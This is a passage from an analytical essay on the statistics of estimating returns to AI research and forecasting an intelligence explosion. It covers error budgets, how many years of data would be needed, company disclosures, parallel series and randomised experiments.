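Dividing the tenfold rate by ln 3 also mixes two definitions. The threefold rate covers the main training run over 2012 to 2023, while the tenfold rate covers all training and gives more weight to recent years. A matching measure of input would include effort spent on later stages of training and on data, as well as the computation that AI coding systems use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If such computation averaged just over 2 percent of research spending during that period, it would lift input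 growth from threefold to about 3.7-fold a year, enough to cancel the reversal.

The tenfold rate is also hard to reconcile with the slope of 6.5. Together they imply that better methods alone add 15 points a year. Training computation has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 more. Yet the 16-point rise between the two Claude models took more than a year. A threefold rate fits much better, since it implies a total of about 17 points a year. If efficiency does grow tenfold a year, the slope can be at most about 4.2, which puts the threshold at 11 percent or more, above the observed 9 percent.

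This check is rough because it relies on only two models, both from Anthropic, which has not published how much computation it used to train them. Still, it suggests that changing only the efficiency rate exaggerates the effect. A lower slope raises estimated efficiency growth but also makes each efficiency gain less valuable, so the two errors partly cancel.

In a note for METR, team members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

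### An error budget

All three assessments compare kr with 1, and on the steady path

ln(kr) = ln g_A − ln g_I + ln k

If the errors in the three terms are independent, their variances add, so each term's contribution to the spread can be calculated. The table treats each range as an 80 percent interval on the logarithmic scale.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Standard deviation (log scale) | Share of variance, k up to 1 | Share of variance, k up to 2 |
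|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_A | 0.69 to 3.91 | 0.68 | 60% | 43% |
| Model structure, k | 0.33 to 1, or 0.33 to 2 | 0.43 or 0.70 | 25% | 46% |
| Input growth, g_I | 0.56 to 1.35 | 0.34 | 15% | 11% |

The efficiency range of 2 to 50-fold is Epoch AI's. For input, the lower end comes from the earlier example in which research outside the laboratory initially makes up nine tenths of useful effort, and the upper end allows for falling computation prices. The lowest k is Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed hardware. A k of 1 means no bottleneck, and a k of 2 adds Forethought's doubling for capability.

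Input growth contributes least to the uncertainty in both versions. Which of the other two contributes more depends on whether capability gains count as extra research effort. Learning g_A exactly would cut the total standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.55 if k is at most 1, and from 1.03 to 0.78 if k can reach 2. With k at most 1, a 90 percent interval would shrink from a factor of 4.2 on either side of the centre to a factor of 2.5.

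These shares depend on judgements about the ranges and on the assumption that the three sources are independent, although the slope of the capability index affects both estimated efficiency growth and the value of each efficiency gain.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated a similar budget by simulation. In this model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. More capable AI systems can do a larger share of the tasks, while more efficient ones supply more research labour from the same chips. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips across more tasks, while the tasks that only people can do remain a bottleneck if only efficiency improves. Capability and efficiency have separate rates of return, and both have to exceed 1.

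Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations. If the efficiency return is roughly log-normal, it has about a 56 percent chance of exceeding 1, so most of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs comes from efficiency.

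Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, and learning all the other inputs would resolve 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent presumably comes from interactions, since the same efficiency rate can be high enough for acceleration with some values of the other inputs and too low with others. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

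This budget doesn't account for the choice of model. Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out limits on computation for training and experiments. The choice of model also changes the role of capability. In the Forethought calculation, capability gains double r, but in Tadepalli's model they can't make up for a low return on efficiency.

### Two readings of a range around 1

Such estimates may be too loose to guide anyone's beliefs. Erdil and colleagues used a very wide prior that gives even odds that r exceeds 1 before any data. After adjustments and simulations, the published probabilities are 49 percent and about 60 percent, which is hardly a change. A commenter on the Forethought paper worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence that the estimates constrain the forecast. Removing one judgement-based adjustment can move the probability from 61 percent to 22 or 87 percent,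 which supports that worry.

On the other reading, a range around 1 is informative because it counts against confident predictions in either direction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argue that the stakes justify preparing now. Their argument holds as long as acceleration has a substantial probability, which is possible even when the interval for r is wide. However, the estimates they cite use counts of papers, and Ho and Whitfill's laboratory measure gives a lower value.

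The second reading is more persuasive as a guide to action, but the first is right about the precise percentages. The estimates narrow the plausible values of r. The prior's 90 percent range is 0.027 to 37.5, and Davidson and Houlden's is 0.4 to 3.6, though much of the narrowing comes from assumptions about steady growth and from judgement. The narrower range is still too wide to settle whether r is above 1.

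With a standard deviation of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale, the median would have to be at least 3.0 for 95 percent confidence in acceleration, and at most 0.33 for 95 percent confidence against it. Davidson and Houlden's calculation reaches 3 only before they apply the last two reductions. Ho and Whitfill's value falls to 0.32 only if computation keeps its full weight when researchers become abundant, an assumption nobody has been able to test.

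## How many more years of data would narrow the range

Extending a ten-year record to 20 years cuts the error in the estimated growth rate by about two thirds if progress fluctuates around a fixed trend. If progress doesn't return to a fixed trend after it fluctuates, the error falls by less than a third.

### Fixed trends and wandering progress

Suppose the logarithm of efficiency follows a straight line, and each yearly observation misses the line by an independent error with a standard deviation of s. With n observations, the slope of the fitted line has a standard error of

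s√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

For long records, the standard error of the estimated trend shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), where n is the number of years of data, because a longer record contains more observations and spreads them over a wider range of dates.

Now suppose a lucky year raises efficiency permanently, so the next year starts from the higher level. Efficiency is then a random walk with drift. The estimated growth rate is the average of n independent yearly changes, so its standard error is s/√n. The table uses s = 0.5 in both cases.

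| Years | Error in growth rate, fixed trend | Error in growth rate, wandering progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies. They forecast later costs from the data available at past dates and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. On average the random walk predicted costs better than a fixed trend, especially over short periods. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test each series separately for a random walk, so Farmer and Lafond pooled the forecast errors of all 53.

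Real efficiency records contain both kinds of noise. If m is the typical measurement error in ln A, a growth rate calculated from the first and last values has a variance of

s²/n + 2m²/n²

With m = 0.69 (a factor of two) and s = 0.4, most of the error comes from measurement in records shorter than about six years, and from the wandering in longer ones.

### Telling an r of 1.2 from an r of 1

If efficiency and research input both wander, with independent yearly shocks of s_A and s_I and the same growth rate g, the standard error of r is about

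√(s_A² + s_I²) / (g√n)

If efficiency and input both triple each year (g ≈ 1.1), with shocks of 0.4 to efficiency and 0.3 to input, the error in r is 0.20 after five years, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 20.

If the true r is 1.2 and input grows at 1.1 a year, efficiency grows at 1.32, which is 0.22 faster than if r were 1. To detect that difference in 80 percent of reruns with a two-sided 5 percent test, it must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This requires (2.8 × 0.5/0.22)² ≈ 40 years of data. If the same shocks were independent errors around fixed trends, eight years would be enough.

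The shock sizes are assumptions, and the required time grows with the square of the shock size. The table shows the required time with the shocks halved and doubled. The last two columns include two extra years because researchers also have to estimate the size of the shocks.

| Yearly shocks to efficiency and input | Error in r, 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Years to tell 1.2 from 1 | Years to tell 1.5 from 1 |
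|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 164 | 28 |

The few records that could calibrate the efficiency shock suggest a figure above 0.4. Yearly changes in the AlexNet record had a standard deviation of 0.70 between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019. With that value and an input shock of 0.3, it would take about 95 years to tell 1.2 from 1. Some of the 0.70 is measurement error, and a record for one accuracy target probably moves more unevenly than a whole field does. Language models have no yearly series to check.

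Input may be steadier. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If individual years were spread evenly over that range, the input shock would be only 0.12. But even with no input shocks, the required time would still be about 28 years if the efficiency shock were 0.4.

Fewer years may be enough under the Jones law, because a positive β pulls efficiency back towards its path after a lucky year. With β = 0.5 and efficiency tripling each year, only about 45 percent of a deviation remains after a year. A regression of ln A on ln I could then distinguish 1.2 from 1 in roughly 12 years with the middle row's shocks. With β = 0.05, a deviation takes more than 12 years to halve, and the estimate of 40 years is nearly right. A decade of data is not enough to estimate β precisely enough to choose between these cases. Runs of good years,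 or a few improvements much larger than the rest, would increase the number of years needed in every case.

### Why monthly data barely help

Collecting data monthly instead of yearly gives 12 times as many observations but hardly improves the estimate of an average growth rate. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.4, independent monthly shocks have one of 0.4/√12 ≈ 0.115. Over ten years, the average monthly change has a standard error of 0.115/√120 ≈ 0.0105. Multiplying by 12 to get a yearly rate gives 0.126, the same as the standard error from ten yearly observations, 0.4/√10.

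*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) derives this result for share prices. The precision of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the record, but more observations within the same record make the estimate of the variance more precise. The standard error of the variance is about one nineteenth as large with daily data as with yearly data.

Merton's data show how slowly an estimated average becomes more precise. From 1926 to 1978, US shares returned on average 0.655 percent a month more than safe government bills, with a monthly standard deviation of 5.881 percent. Even with 624 months of data, a simple 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.19 to 1.12 percent a month.

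More frequent data can still help a researcher plan, because the number of years needed depends on volatility, which frequent data measures more precisely. Suppose ten yearly observations of the difference between efficiency growth and input growth have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is 0.34 to 0.91, so distinguishing returns of 1.2 from 1 could take about 20 to 135 years. With 120 monthly observations, the interval would be 0.44 to 0.57, and the time needed would be 32 to 53 years.

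This works only if the monthly values are accurate. With a twofold measurement error in each value of A, monthly changes would imply a yearly shock of 3.4 when the true one is 0.4. Merton describes a similar limit for shares. If a share last trades an hour before the market closes, the recorded weekly change covers 167 hours instead of 168, which hardly matters. But over a six-hour trading day, the missing hour makes the variance wrong by about 17 percent. AI models appear months apart, and often some time after their developers finish them, so a monthly series would mostly reflect when models were released.

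### Errors that do not shrink with time

A longer record also does not correct bias in a proxy for research effort. If an author count grows 20 percent faster than true research effort, the estimate of r is 17 percent too low, and if it grows 20 percent slower, the estimate is 25 percent too high.

The table combines a proxy error of 0.20 in r with the random error from the middle row of the previous table. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

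| Years | Random error | Proxy error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

After about five years of data, the proxy is the larger source of error. Adding 30 years of data to the first ten would reduce the combined error by only about 0.03. However long researchers waited, they could not distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 1. An ordinary confidence interval would not show this limit because it includes only the random part of the error.

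### If r changes while the data accumulate

A 40-year estimate is useful only if r stays roughly the same for 40 years. That seems unlikely, because AI systems have begun to do part of the research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement, reports that internal coding's share of the company's research computation rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it started at 1 percent or less. The amount of text processed by the company's AI agents rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

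The change could distort the estimate of r even if λ and β stayed fixed. Suppose research input grows at 1.1 a year by the usual measures, but AI agents add a further 0.22 a year that nobody counts. If the true r is 1, efficiency growth eventually rises to 1.32 and the measured r to 1.2. The uncounted input would then account for the whole difference between 1 and 1.2, which takes 40 years of data to establish.

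The true returns could also rise or fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect research effort to respond more strongly to each gain in capability as models improve. They also describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that determine efficiency. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the computation, and AI makes one ten times as efficient. Total computation falls by 45 percent, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even an infinite improvement in that process could only double overall efficiency. A measurement taken during the spurt would overstate the returns available afterwards.

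When r drifts, old data eventually do more harm than good. Suppose r changes by δ each year. An average over the last n years describes the middle of that period, so it misses the current value by δn/2. If σ/√n is the random error, the expected squared error is

σ²/n + (δn/2)²

The first term falls as the window gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

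n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

If r instead follows a random walk with yearly steps of typical size d, the second term becomes d²n/3 and the best window is √3 × σ/d. The table uses σ = 0.45, from the middle row of the shock table.

| Yearly change in r | Best window, steady drift | Error in current r | Best window, random drift | Error in current r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 years | 0.18 | 39 years | 0.10 |
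| 0.05 | 5.5 years | 0.24 | 16 years | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 3.5 years | 0.30 | 8 years | 0.23 |

Telling an r of 1.2 from 1 requires an error of about 0.07, and none of these windows gives an error that small. Fitting a straight-line trend to r would remove the bias from steady drift but double the random error in the latest value. With a ten-year record, the error would be 0.29, which is larger than that of the best simple average for a drift of 0.05.

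The yearly change in r is unknown, so nobody can calculate the best window for AI research. Merton faced a similar choice. He divided his 52 years of data into periods and treated the relation between risk and return as constant within each one. He noted that estimating each period separately wasted earlier data, and suggested using past estimates to form a prior for the next period. For r, such a prior should widen with each passing year.

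### Watching for acceleration directly

If AI systems took over all of the research, observers could test for acceleration without estimating r first. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled progress as a sequence of separate ideas, each of which multiplies software quality by the same factor. When r exceeds 1, every idea shortens the average wait for the next one. They calculated how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish this pattern from a constant rate of arrival:

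n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the amount each idea adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of each kind of mistake. If each idea improves software by a proportion h, then ℓ = β(r − 1) ln(1 + h).

Li and colleagues illustrate this with Chan and colleagues' central estimates, a β of 1.01 and an r of 1.386. If each idea improves software by 10 percent, ℓ is 0.037 and the observer needs about 29 ideas to learn the answer. At a starting pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, 29 ideas take about 11 months on average. That is about two thirds of the average time software quality takes to become infinite in the same model, which is 17 months. With r = 1.1, the test takes about 70 ideas and 32 months, and software quality becomes infinite after 65 months.

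The formula also assumes that the observer knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive. If the observer has to estimate that rate from the same ideas, the number of ideas needed rises by a factor of about 1.6, to 45. By the time 45 ideas have arrived, almost 14 of the 17 months have passed.

No real observer sees every useful idea as it arrives. Li and colleagues point to the 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The company withdrew three the next day after someone found a sign error. Counts of papers or experiments aren't a reliable measure of useful ideas either, since many papers and experiments contribute nothing to efficiency. The calculation is best read as a limit on how early anyone could detect acceleration, even with perfect records.

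### What companies could disclose

AI companies could immediately reduce several errors by publishing records they already hold. Old records are especially useful because they also lengthen the series. Whitfill and Wu had to assemble outside estimates of staffing and computation for DeepMind from 2014 and OpenAI from 2016, though the companies presumably know their own figures for those years.

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most:

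- the computation used to train each model since 2024, including the stages after the main training run
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers
- spending on experimental computation, by research area and over time
- spending on running AI models for research, for which they found no public data
- total research spending, with a price index that the company constructs for its own inputs

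The first item concerns the numerator of r. Ho, Denain and colleagues had slopes of capability against computation for only three model families, so the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to more than a thousandfold. Slopes for 12 families, if equally scattered, would narrow the range to about 4- to 11-fold. This would not require more years of data, but the companies would have to release figures for groups of models that share a training recipe.

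The other items concern the denominator, the growth rate of research inputs. If companies disclosed their research inputs to within 5 percent for two dates three years apart, the error in the growth rate would be about √2 × 0.05/3 ≈ 0.024 a year. For an input that triples each year, that is about 2 percent of the growth rate, compared with 20 percent in the earlier example. Uncertainty about research outside those companies would remain.

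Two outside estimates of the ratio of research to training differ 27-fold, probably because they count different activities as research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report in which research spending was a third of training spending. If the true ratio had tripled over three years, assuming it was constant would understate growth in research computation by (ln 3)/3 ≈ 0.37 a year.

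The price index matters because computation gets cheaper while salaries rise. Suppose total research spending triples each year, with two thirds going to computation and the rest to wages. If the price of computation falls by a quarter each year and wages grow at 0.10, input prices fall at 0.16 a year overall, so research input grows at 1.26 instead of 1.10. An r of 1.0 based on spending alone becomes 0.87. The spending weights measure each input's effect on research only if the company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, they reflect what the company believes about its inputs.

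In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months, but could release much more. Chan and colleagues say policymakers' first priority should be visibility into AI companies' automation of research. However, disclosure can't remove the effect of luck, because even perfect records of a ten-year period would provide only ten years of data.

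### Parallel series from other algorithms

Tracking algorithms in many fields at once adds data without a longer wait. Ten fields observed for ten years provide 100 field-years. If their shocks are independent and they all have the same r, the middle row's error falls from 0.14 to 0.045. If the shocks have a correlation of 0.3 because the fields share ideas and hardware, the ten fields provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the error is 0.09.

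Fields probably don't all have the same r, and pooling their data can't remove the difference between language models and the average field. With τ at 0.43, r in a new field typically differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.5, even when researchers know the centre exactly. Data from more fields would mainly improve the estimate of τ. The relative error of that estimate is roughly 1/√(2(m − 1)) for m precisely measured fields, which is 35 percent with five fields and 10 percent with 50.

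Parallel series could also show what kind of noise affects software progress, which determines whether the wait is eight years or 40. Farmer and Lafond's approach would suit this question because it gives each technology its own average rate and volatility but assumes that the same kind of random process governs them all. Their cost data can't simply be used to estimate the size of the shocks for AI, because they found that volatility is related to how fast a technology improves, and few technologies improve as fast as AI software.

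### Randomised experiments

The effects of researchers and computation are hard to separate in historical data, because AI companies have increased both together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

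A researcher would learn most of what they want to know about inputs from three comparisons. Suppose that, compared with a normal team, a team with twice the researchers makes 15 percent more progress, one with twice the computation makes 20 percent more, and one with twice as much of both makes 50 percent more.

- Doubling everything multiplies progress by 2^λ, so λ = ln 1.5/ln 2 ≈ 0.58.
- The separate gains multiply to 1.15 × 1.20 = 1.38, which is less than 1.5. Researchers and computation are therefore complements.
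- If the separate gains had multiplied to more than 1.5, the two would be substitutes.

The number of teams needed depends on how much the experiment changes their computation. Suppose a one percent rise in computation increases progress by 0.33 percent, and the logarithm of progress varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.8. Detecting the effect of doubling computation with 80 percent power would take about 190 teams in each group. Detecting the effect of a tenfold increase would take about 17. With so few teams, the tenfold experiment would also use only about a third as much computation in total. But it would measure the average response over a wide range of budgets instead of the response at today's budgets.

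Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. But copies of one model share blind spots, so 190 copies would provide less independent evidence than 190 separate teams. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers the three questions directly. Managers could answer within weeks, but they would be giving opinions about experiments that nobody has run.

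These trials would estimate λ and the weight on computation, the main unknown in the value of k. They would not estimate β, because efficiency hardly changes during a short trial. But knowing λ would help estimate β more precisely from historical data. In the US productivity data, fixing λ at 0.5 would reduce the standard error of β from 2.5 to about 0.6, because the estimates of λ and β rise and fall together.

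Teams could also start from older and newer versions of the same program, which would vary A directly and give some evidence about β. But teams starting from an older version would already know many of the later improvements.

### Whether small experiments transfer

Most researchers outside the largest companies can only run small experiments, and their results may not apply to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests a 20-fold gain for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

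Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or continuous growth rates of 0.41 and 0.92. With the same research effort, an estimate of r from small models would be less than half the estimate from frontier models. Ho and Whitfill propose testing directly how well algorithms from small runs work in large ones, but note that a test at the frontier needs as much computation as a frontier training run.

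Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution falls from 2.58 to −0.10 if experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. The standard error of the lower estimate is 0.18 by the usual method and 0.42 by simulation. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the error, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

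They account for transfer from small experiments to large ones with a factor x, which is 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of the size are equally informative. A constant x doesn't change their estimate or the conditions for acceleration, because it only multiplies the number of experiments by a fixed amount. Acceleration becomes easier if x rises as AI researchers get better at extrapolating from small runs. Testing for this would require comparing how well weaker and stronger researchers, human or AI, predict large-scale results from small ones.

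Small gains at small scale may also reflect what researchers were trying to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the hardware they already had. A trial with a fixed computing budget could test this by rewarding teams only for improvements at that scale. Researchers would still need a large training run to find out which of those improvements carry over to larger scales.
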